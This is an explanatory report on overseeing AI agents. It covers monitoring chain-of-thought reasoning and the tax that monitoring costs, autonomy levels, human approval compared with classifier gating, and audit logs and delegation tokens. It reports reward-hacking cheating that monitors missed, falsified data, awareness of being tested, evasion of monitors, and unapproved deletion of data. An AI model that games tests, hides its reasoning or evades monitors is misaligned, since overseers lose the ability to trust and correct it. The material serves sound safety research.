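Suppose a large model costs four times as much per token as a small one. On low effort, the large model writes 500 tokens per problem and solves 70 per cent of them. The small model solves the same share but writes 4,000 tokens per problem, so it costs twice as much to run and gives a monitor eight times as much text to work with. For the same doubled budget, the large model could have written 1,000 tokens per problem and might have solved 74 per cent. By choosing the small model, the deployer gives up those 4 percentage points to make the reasoning easier to monitor. Guan and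 colleagues call this loss the monitorability tax, and OpenAI also uses the term for the extra computing.

To measure the tax, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the pretraining budget of the smallest, and gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. The researchers ran each model at several levels of effort and compared the monitorability of models with equal average scores on three standard tests. They found that a deployer could often get much higher monitorability, with a small loss of capability, by switching to a smaller model at higher effort. This is probably because a larger model does more calculation per token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down.

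The size of the tax is uncertain. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the small models might do worse on unfamiliar work. The comparison also left out waiting time, which would matter to a customer on the telephone but hardly to an insurer that processes claims overnight. Still, deployers can limit the tax to uses where the stakes justify it, and unlike weight-sparse training, this approach requires no new kind of model.

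Follow-up questions can make models somewhat easier to monitor with even less overhead. After models had answered, the researchers asked them questions such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and gave the monitor the new reasoning. This helped most when the original reasoning was short, and a deployer would need to do it only when someone wanted to investigate. The follow-up answers alone helped less than the reasoning behind them.

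### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

Reasoning tokens cost money, so developers have an incentive to train models to write fewer of them. Anwar and colleagues tested how such training affects monitorability and how much of the damage they could undo. They rewarded GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, for reaching correct answers in less text. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer) and for legibility, and the researchers combined the ratings into a monitorability score. On hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

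They then trained the shortened model to write reasoning that says more about its answer. For each question x, the model produces n attempts, each with reasoning z and an answer o. The reward for attempt i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) × [log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k))]

where |o_i| is the answer's length in tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The formula compares how likely the answer is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all n attempts. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the reasoning has made the answer four times as likely and earns a positive reward. If the reasoning is so vague that any of the other texts would have led to the answer equally well, the reward is zero.

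The training concentrates on the least informative texts. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given piece of reasoning, which leaves the model less room to give ordinary words a private meaning. The training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one.

The results below are for the model after 200 steps of shortening, under the looser of two limits on how much its behaviour could change.

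| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept | Accuracy: original model | Accuracy: shortened | Accuracy: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |

Shortening the reasoning made the model both less accurate and harder to monitor. Retraining improved both, but used up 18 to 28 per cent of the tokens that shortening had saved. On these tests, capability and monitorability rose and fell together, and both traded off against running cost. When the researchers gave the same training to the original model, its accuracy changed by less than a point on the first two tests and rose by about three points on the mathematics test, which has only 60 problems. But its reasoning on the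 science questions grew from an average of 71 sentences to 115.

The aims conflicted more directly in another experiment. A small coding model cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught only 1.4 per cent of the cheating.

| Version | Correct programs | Cheating caught | Other attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
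| Retrained, with the limit on changed behaviour | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, without the limit | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

The version without the limit had a higher g-mean² (about 0.44 against 0.36), but it wrote less than half as many correct programs, and its results varied widely between training runs. A developer who chose by monitorability alone would pick the less capable model. Still, both retrained versions beat the original model on both aims and cheated much less.

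This evidence comes mostly from models that the researchers had damaged on purpose, and the scores in the first experiment are another model's ratings of the text. A third experiment is more reassuring on both points, because the researchers retrained undamaged models and had monitors predict from partial reasoning whether the response would be safe. The monitors' balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50 per cent) rose by 3 to 11 points on three safety benchmarks. It is unknown whether the method would work on the strongest agents.

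### The fall in GPT-6 Astra

In 2025 there was little sign that training more capable models would make them harder to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs and then mostly held steady, although it dipped noticeably in the middle of one. They warned that larger runs might differ.

OpenAI reported a fall in monitorability when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes this mostly to length, because Astra writes shorter reasoning and more often writes almost none. When the researchers compared reasoning of equal length, much of the gap between the models closed. A deployer could therefore regain some monitorability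 by paying for more reasoning.

Longer reasoning did not close every gap. In the medical cases, adding the patient's own guess shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for the diagnosis. This may be worse for a forum than having no reasoning, since a medical board could read such a text and approve of it. But Astra's final answers mentioned the patient's guess more often than Sol's did, and monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra overall. OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests. When monitors could also see the reasoning, Astra was still generally harder to monitor.

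The fall seems connected to capability. When OpenAI prevented the models from reasoning in writing, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A model that needs to write less leaves less evidence of its reasoning, even if nobody has trained it to hide anything. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to.

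OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests indicated that the model misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. A model that is harder to monitor could collect fewer flags for the same conduct, so the comparison may favour Astra. The effect may be small, because much of the serious misbehaviour that OpenAI describes, such as deleting cloud data without approval, is visible in the model's actions. OpenAI now also monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It has pledged not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit unless it finds another way to show that its models behave well.

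A pledge by one company may not hold if its competitors save money by abandoning readable reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a dispute about Astra's looped design, in which text passes through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, which other companies might extend until their models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If all developers had to meet such a standard, none could gain an advantage over the others by avoiding the monitorability tax.

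### Who can read the reasoning

A developer can normally read everything its model writes, but its customers often can't. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the documentation of several providers. OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Google displayed full reasoning in its own console, but programs that called its models received only a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the reasoning is genuine without revealing it. Ansari found that Anthropic offered raw reasoning, a summary or a signature. But Guan and colleagues excluded Anthropic's Claude 4 models from their comparison because they could obtain only summaries, so access may depend on the model and the date.

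Suppose an insurer's AI agent runs on a model whose developer releases only summaries of its reasoning. The agent refuses a customer's claim, she complains to the ombudsman, and the ombudsman asks the insurer why. The insurer can provide a summary, which another model may have written, but neither the insurer nor the ombudsman can check whether it left out a sentence about her postcode. The developer may hold the full text, but it has no dealings with the customer.

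Ansari describes OpenAI's policy as a deliberate safety choice, and there is a reasonable argument for it. If the public could read everything a model wrote, complaints about offensive or embarrassing passages would push the developer to train the reasoning to look better. The model might then learn to leave out incriminating parts, which is why OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Developers also have reason to withhold raw reasoning because it may contain dangerous details left out of the final answer, and because a competitor could use it to train a rival model.

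These are good arguments against publishing all reasoning, but much weaker ones against showing it in confidence to an auditor, a regulator or a court. A confidential reader creates little pressure to make the text presentable and will not build a rival model. Withholding the text from everyone also leaves the developer as the only judge of evidence about its own product. Even OpenAI's researchers could not compare their models with several leading competitors because the reasoning was withheld.

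Access to a model's reasoning can change what an outside examiner concludes. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. This was a huge improvement in behaviour, but Astra's reasoning showed that it often recognised that it was being tested. At one high effort setting, it mentioned this in 41 per cent of samples, against 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5, which Apollo used for comparison because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. Given Astra's awareness of testing and the short time available, Apollo decided that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model was.

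Developers could also publish measurements of monitorability while keeping the reasoning itself private. OpenAI has promised to report such results for its future leading reasoning models for as long as the chain of thought remains an important part of its safety strategy. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each of five conditions on which monitoring depends, including whether the reasoning is readable. Developers could choose the best available way to measure each. Regulators could use these indicators to notice a decline like Astra's, but the insurer's customer could not learn from an average over thousands of tests why the agent refused her claim. For that, someone she can appeal to needs the right to see the reasoning in her case, and the developer must have kept it.

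## How much an agent may do without human approval

Written reasoning mostly helps people judge an agent's actions afterwards. Requiring approval before an action also lets a person prevent it. But approval slows the agent down, and people who approve hundreds of actions tend to stop reading them. When one developer compared human approval with an automated check, people caught far fewer dangerous commands. Approval seems to work better for plans than for single steps, and someone still has to be accountable for the actions that nobody reviews.

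### Autonomy and agency

Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person must approve or intervene. An insurer, for example, could have a clerk approve everything its claims agent does, only the large payments, or nothing. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean what an agent can see and change. Agency depends on the tools and data that people give the agent, so a careless claims agent with full access to the payment system has much more agency than an expert one with no access.

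Safin and Balta divide each into five levels, and adapt the levels of autonomy from earlier work by Feng and colleagues.

| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: gives every command | Work on the text it receives |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the work with the agent | Use safe internal tools, such as a form checker |
| 3 | Consultant: confirms the direction of the agent's plan | Read outside sources but change nothing |
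| 4 | Approver: signs off consequential actions | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Observer: monitors and can intervene | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

Autonomy and agency are separate scales, so an agent can be at level 5 for autonomy and level 3 for agency. Safin and Balta's example is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings for staff. Nobody approves its work, but it cannot alter any official record, so its mistakes do limited damage. An agent with low autonomy and high agency might update records and send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step. An agent low on both is hardly worth having, because someone must paste in each document and copy out the summary. An agent high on both, such as one that files contracts by itself, would save the most work and is the hardest to justify.

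An agent with more autonomy can safely have less agency, because people have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. An organisation that wants more autonomy must usually give the agent less power to do damage, or find a model that makes fewer mistakes. Safin and Balta sketch this relationship as a set of curves but have not measured it. A team can use their scheme to list its options, but not to find the point at which an agent has too much autonomy.

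A manager's approval doesn't make a mistaken payment any easier to recover. Whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, so designers can make an agent safer without adding approvals. The insurer could have its agent enter each payment as pending, so that staff can cancel it before any money moves. It could also build a £500 limit into the payment tool, which would then reject any larger payment the model submitted. Safin and Balta call the first measure write staging and the second tool fencing.

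People can step in at a fixed point in the work (a checkpoint) or only when the agent is unsure (escalation). Safin and Balta describe a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. At first, an expert had to confirm every email. As the system became more accurate, the designers replaced this checkpoint with escalation, and an expert saw only the items about which the system had low confidence. Escalation misses items that the system misroutes with high confidence, but the department that receives one can notice the mistake. An insurer whose agent emails a wrong refusal to a customer lacks this second check, because no colleague receives the email.

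### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building any agent at the highest level of autonomy. They define such an agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

One argument starts from how much of a program the model controls. In the simplest systems, the program just prints what the model writes. In more autonomous systems, the model chooses which tools to use, and at higher levels it also chooses when to use them and when to stop. In all of these systems, developers decide what code the agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. But an agent that can write and run any code may do things that no developer foresaw, including bypassing the controls meant to stop it.

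Mistakes also become more serious. A reader may notice a wrong fact in a model's text before anyone relies on it, but an agent that takes many steps can act on that fact and then build on the result. Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They found growing benefits for some, such as efficiency, but growing risks for safety, security and privacy. They saw many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit.

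They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could start a war. But the people who caught the error had a second source of evidence and the authority to call off the response. A clerk who sees one line of a payment request and an "approve" button has much less information.

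Mitchell and colleagues drew on research papers, product descriptions and news reports, and did not count accidents. They make a plausible case that risk rises with autonomy, but they cannot show how fast it rises or when a gain in usefulness justifies the added risk. Their definition of a fully autonomous agent is also narrower than their title suggests. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, but whether they are fully autonomous depends on the limits that someone set beforehand. Many could qualify as semi-autonomous, the kind of agent Mitchell and colleagues favour because it retains some human control.

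Requiring human approval for every action would remove much of the reason for having an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that agents are useful because people can set a goal without specifying every step. A driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and it has no time to consult anyone when it must avoid a collision. Chai and Railton accept that people lose some control and oversight as a result. In office work, if a task takes 200 actions and a person spends ten seconds approving each, approval takes about 33 minutes of that person's attention, and the agent can't work overnight.

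But Mitchell and colleagues do not propose such a rule. They could presumably accept a taxi if the passenger chooses the destination and can stop the car. The practical disagreement is over which decisions people should keep making, and people who use agents every day have begun to decide this for themselves.

### How people supervise agents in practice

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this question. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied its coding agent, Claude Code, and agents that other organisations had built on its models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve its actions unless they changed the settings.

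People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. For people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. New users interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

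The researchers' explanation is that experienced users supervise differently. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information.

This explanation fits the figures, but so do others. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, so those who remain may have been more trusting from the start. An interruption shows that somebody was watching during that turn, but nobody knows how closely people watched the other 91 per cent. Watching also helps only when the user has time to act, as when an agent is rewriting a file badly, and not when it has just deleted a database.

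People were less involved in more complex work. For agents that other organisations built on Claude, the researchers estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, the agent made up for some of the difference by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking for clarification is a form of escalation, although the researchers could not tell whether the agent asked at the right moments.

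Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in this conclusion, since it sells the agent. But its data also suggest that a person could approve only the irreversible actions, which appeared to make up 0.8 per cent of the total, or 8 in every 1,000. The share would probably be higher for an insurer, whose business is paying claims, and this rule would first require a reliable way to identify irreversible actions.

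### Human review when output doubles

A programmer who lets an agent work alone can still have someone check the finished code. In most software teams, programmers submit each set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code. This review matters more when nobody approved the agent's individual steps.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its pull requests per engineer by using AI. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to that of colleagues in the same month, and cautiously estimated that AI multiplied output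 by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI.

More people were also submitting work, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The company coped mostly by using AI to review code as well.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
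|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A review containing a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests in total, even though the share they commented on fell. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. Reviewers wrote comments on 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number without any written comment rose much more, from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

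It is hard to tell what the company lost. It did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But these measures miss faults that take a long time to appear and code that will be hard to maintain. Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues. If a change causes harm a year later, the company may have fewer people who can explain it, even if the code was no worse than before.

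This company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for its main tools, so others may see smaller effects. But studies of other projects suggest that a lot of AI-written code gets little human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, although someone may have read them without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell, even for work with no detectable use of AI. Reviewers may therefore be giving less attention to all code.

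### People against an automated check

People also approve single commands without much scrutiny. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Plans give users something to judge, and they come up far less often.

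Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check. For most riskier actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway the decision. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over.

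Anthropic compared this system with human approval before making it the default for most individual subscribers and small teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The research firm that hired the testers recorded whether they approved it, and the classifier judged the same commands.

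The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

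Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have blocked 943 dangerous commands and let 110 through. The classifier alone blocked 6 fewer, so adding a person raises the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught only about 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. People may therefore be least helpful where the classifier fails, though six cases are too few to be sure.

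Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. If an agent asked for approval 200 times in a session, three-quarters of its requests would go to someone who had already answered at least 50.

Auto mode also appears to increase output. Users on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans who adopted it submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests. The comparison was not randomised, so keener or busier programmers may have been more likely to adopt it, and somebody has to review the extra work. But an organisation may gain both speed and safety by switching to auto mode if the alternative is a tired person who approves nearly everything.

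There are good reasons to be cautious about the experiment. Anthropic ran it on its own product and benefits when customers let agents work for longer. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose own database was at risk. The test also compares the classifier only with ordinary approval, and a specialist with time to examine a few important commands might do much better than the testers.

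Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that a safety system had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These data also have limitations, because users chose which mode to work in and a model graded the harm.

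The classifier also did worse in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which its agent had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses the researchers examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. In an independent stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

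### Who answers for the commands that pass

Suppose one of the 110 commands had been real and had deleted a company's customer records. If a programmer had approved it, their name would be in the log, and the company could easily blame them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

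The programmer does not fit this description perfectly, because they could have refused. But whoever designed the approval process could have known that a person who has already answered 50 requests will approve almost anything. They asked for attention that people rarely sustain, and then recorded the approvals as consent. The programmer may deserve some blame for not reading the command, but the people who chose the process still have to explain why they relied on it.

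Auto mode removes the programmer's name from the decision, and with it both a convenient scapegoat and the nearest person to ask for an explanation. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that accountability belongs earlier in the process. By the time a reviewer sees a result, other people have already chosen what the system should aim for, which data it uses and how it weighs competing goals, and the reviewer may not know about these choices. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for holding people accountable for the visible result but not for the earlier choices.

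Santoro imagines a city that uses one AI system to manage traffic, energy, policing and budgets. After some early success, officials let the system set its own intermediate goals. Investment gradually moves to neighbourhoods that already perform well, and police patrols increase where recorded crime is high, which leads to more recorded crime. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, so a person approving them one at a time would have no reason to reject any. Santoro wants officials to decide beforehand what the system may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone, and when staff must review it or shut it down.

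Claude Code's classifier involves a choice of this kind. By Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but raised misses to 17 per cent of dangerous ones. These rates are rough because the set of dangerous actions was small, but people at Anthropic still had to decide that the exchange was worthwhile. If they treated the 17 per cent as a fact about the machine rather than a result of their decision, they would be using the excuse that Cooper and colleagues warn against.

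Anthropic can be asked to justify that balance, but the company deploying the agents also decides whether they may work with live customer records in auto mode, which outside services to treat as trusted, and what extra rules the classifier should apply. If the company ignores Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes, it is accountable for that choice, whatever the law says about its liability.

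Santoro's argument is most convincing for systems like the city's, where harm comes from a pattern that no single decision reveals. It is weaker for making a large payment or deleting a database, because an attentive person can stop either. Early decisions also involve many people, so moving accountability to those decisions can bring back the problem of many hands unless the organisation names someone as accountable.

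The insurer could name a manager who answers for the agent's limits and for the errors the insurer accepts, and give a few trained clerks time to examine the payments it could not recover. If a customer complained about a refusal, the ombudsman could ask the manager why the agent was allowed to refuse her without approval. To check the answer, the ombudsman would need to know which limits applied that day and who had set them.

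## Records that connect an agent's action to a responsible person

An ombudsman can question a manager about an agent's mistake only if records connect the manager to the mistake. That connection often runs through several agents, tools and companies, and a single missing record can break it. Good records take little time to make, but they can expose private data, and large collections take a lot of work to read. After one incident in 2026, nobody could say for more than a week who was running an agent. After another that year, investigators had records of about 1,200 agents and could reconstruct most of what happened, but only by relying on an AI model to read the records.

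### What to record at each step

Suppose a customer claims £400 for a stolen bicycle, and her insurer refuses because its system finds no police report. Another company's agent carries out one of the four steps in the refusal.

| Step | Authority and limits | Model and instructions | Tools and data | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The claims agent opens the claim | Claims manager; theft claims up to £500 | Model version; claims rules in force that day | Claim form and policy | The police report's number, with a request to find it |
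| 2. A vendor's agent looks for the report | Claims agent, under the vendor's contract; may only search | Vendor's model version and instructions | Police database; the exact number searched and the reply | "No report found" |
| 3. The claims agent refuses the claim | Claims manager; may refuse without a clerk's approval | As in step 1, with any changes since | The vendor's reply and the policy clause | The refusal and its reasons |
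| 4. A mail agent writes to the customer | Claims agent; may send letters about this claim only | Model version and letter template | The customer's address | The letter as sent |

The customer did report the theft, but the search used a report number with two digits swapped. If the claims agent sent the wrong number, the insurer has to explain the mistake. If it sent the right number and the vendor's agent changed it, the insurer still owes the customer an explanation but can demand one from the vendor. To tell which happened, an investigator needs to know exactly what the claims agent sent and what the vendor's agent searched for.

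Provenance is a record that links an action to the model, instructions, data and people behind it. The links from an action back to someone with a duty to answer for it form an answerability chain. The links to people are easy to leave out, because a log that starts when the agent starts work omits the earlier human decisions. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that when an agent deletes a live system, people defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. The insurer therefore needs a record of which manager let the agent refuse claims without approval, and when.

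*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor has to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log can include every action and still not provide all of this. For example, if an entry records a database search but not the search terms, an auditor cannot see whether the agent swapped digits in them. The log also needs to record context. If an agent sends an email after a policy check blocked an earlier version, an auditor needs a record of the blocked attempt to tell whether the agent corrected the email or found a way around the rule.

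One missing field in a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the insurer requires a clerk to approve refusals above £300, but its log has no field for approvals. An auditor reading the log could not tell whether any of these refusals complied. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable, rather than obeyed or broken.

The insurer also has to choose which fields to record before it knows what the forum will ask, because it can later provide only what it kept. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) points out that whoever may have to give an account must decide beforehand what information to preserve.

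### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

An agent identifier is a unique label for a running agent, ideally linked to its model version and the organisation that runs it. A label alone proves little because another program could copy it.

Digital signatures make copying much harder. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. The secret key turns a message into a signature that anyone can check with the public key, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. In 2025 South and colleagues proposed delegation tokens for agents, which are signed permissions that software can read. For the bicycle claim, such tokens could work like this:

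1. The insurer signs a token that lets the claims agent settle theft claims up to £500 until the end of the month. The token also lets it pass on document searches, but not decisions.
2. The claims agent signs a token that lets the vendor's agent search for one police report, and attaches the insurer's token.
3. The police database checks both signatures and confirms that the claims agent had the right to pass on a search. It then runs the search and stores the tokens with the result.

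Anyone who examines the search later can follow the signatures from the vendor's agent to the claims agent to the insurer. The insurer still needs its own record of which manager approved the original token.

Nian and colleagues point out that delegation tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. A token can show that the vendor's agent had permission to search, but not which number it used. A token also identifies whoever holds the key, so it can identify a particular agent only if each agent has its own key. Until early July 2026, many of the agents that OpenAI was training and testing shared one credential for an internal software service, so a log of that credential's use could not, by itself, show which agent had used it.

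In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry also has to alter all the later ones. If the company also signs the entries, outsiders can verify them without relying on the company's own system. Nian and colleagues found only two approaches in their survey that protected records in these ways. Neither method prevents an entry from being false when it is first written, so something other than the agent should write the log.

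### Why handoffs matter

Suppose a chain has ten handoffs and the system fully records each with probability p. Suppose also that the gaps are independent, meaning that a gap at one handoff makes a gap at another neither more nor less likely. The probability that someone can rebuild the whole chain is then p multiplied by itself ten times:

P(whole chain) = p¹⁰

If each handoff independently has a 95 per cent chance of being completely recorded, a chain of ten handoffs has about a 60 per cent chance of being completely recorded. A company that checked handoffs individually could truthfully report that 95 per cent had complete records, even though about four in ten chains had a gap in their records.

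| Complete records, per handoff | Whole chains, if gaps are independent | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

Gaps are rarely independent in practice. If one logging service covers all ten handoffs, an outage may erase every record of a claim. The gaps then fall in a few chains and leave the others whole, which gives the highest share in the table. The lowest share occurs when each gap breaks a different chain. Ten companies with separate systems are more likely to produce scattered gaps than one company with a single system.

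If the chain of records is broken, investigators can still work inwards from both ends and look for other evidence. Nian and colleagues, for example, describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's wording so that an auditor can tell which agent wrote which passage. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent in the main tests, but identified the right agent less than a quarter of the time in a harder test that removed every agent identifier. The method also cannot show whether the agent followed the rules, so it is a poor substitute for a log.

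Another solution is to shorten the part of the chain that a forum needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. In practice, the agent's operator would have to accept the liability. Suppose the company that receives the seventh of ten handoffs accepts it. A forum would then need only the last three records to find someone who must answer for the final action. If each record is available 95 per cent of the time, the forum will have all three about 86 per cent of the time. The bicycle owner would need even fewer records if the insurer answered to her for everything its agents and vendors did. The insurer would still need the complete chain to find the fault and recover its loss.

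### Turning records into shares of responsibility

A complete chain of records may lead to several organisations that contributed to a harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate each one's share. The paper calls for provenance that measures what each party contributed, lets people trace responsibility through verified records, and is available in time for someone to stop the agent. Logs that cover one component at a time may not show the cause, because components that each passed a safety review can still do harm in combination.

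The proposal covers four stages of a system's life. Designers map how its components depend on one another. Engineers record each step and estimate the risk of failure while the agent runs. Before deployment, each party documents its obligations and when it may intervene. Once people are using the system, its operators also look for harms that build up over many interactions, such as a narrowing of users' choices.

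The calculation starts with a party's causal contribution:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

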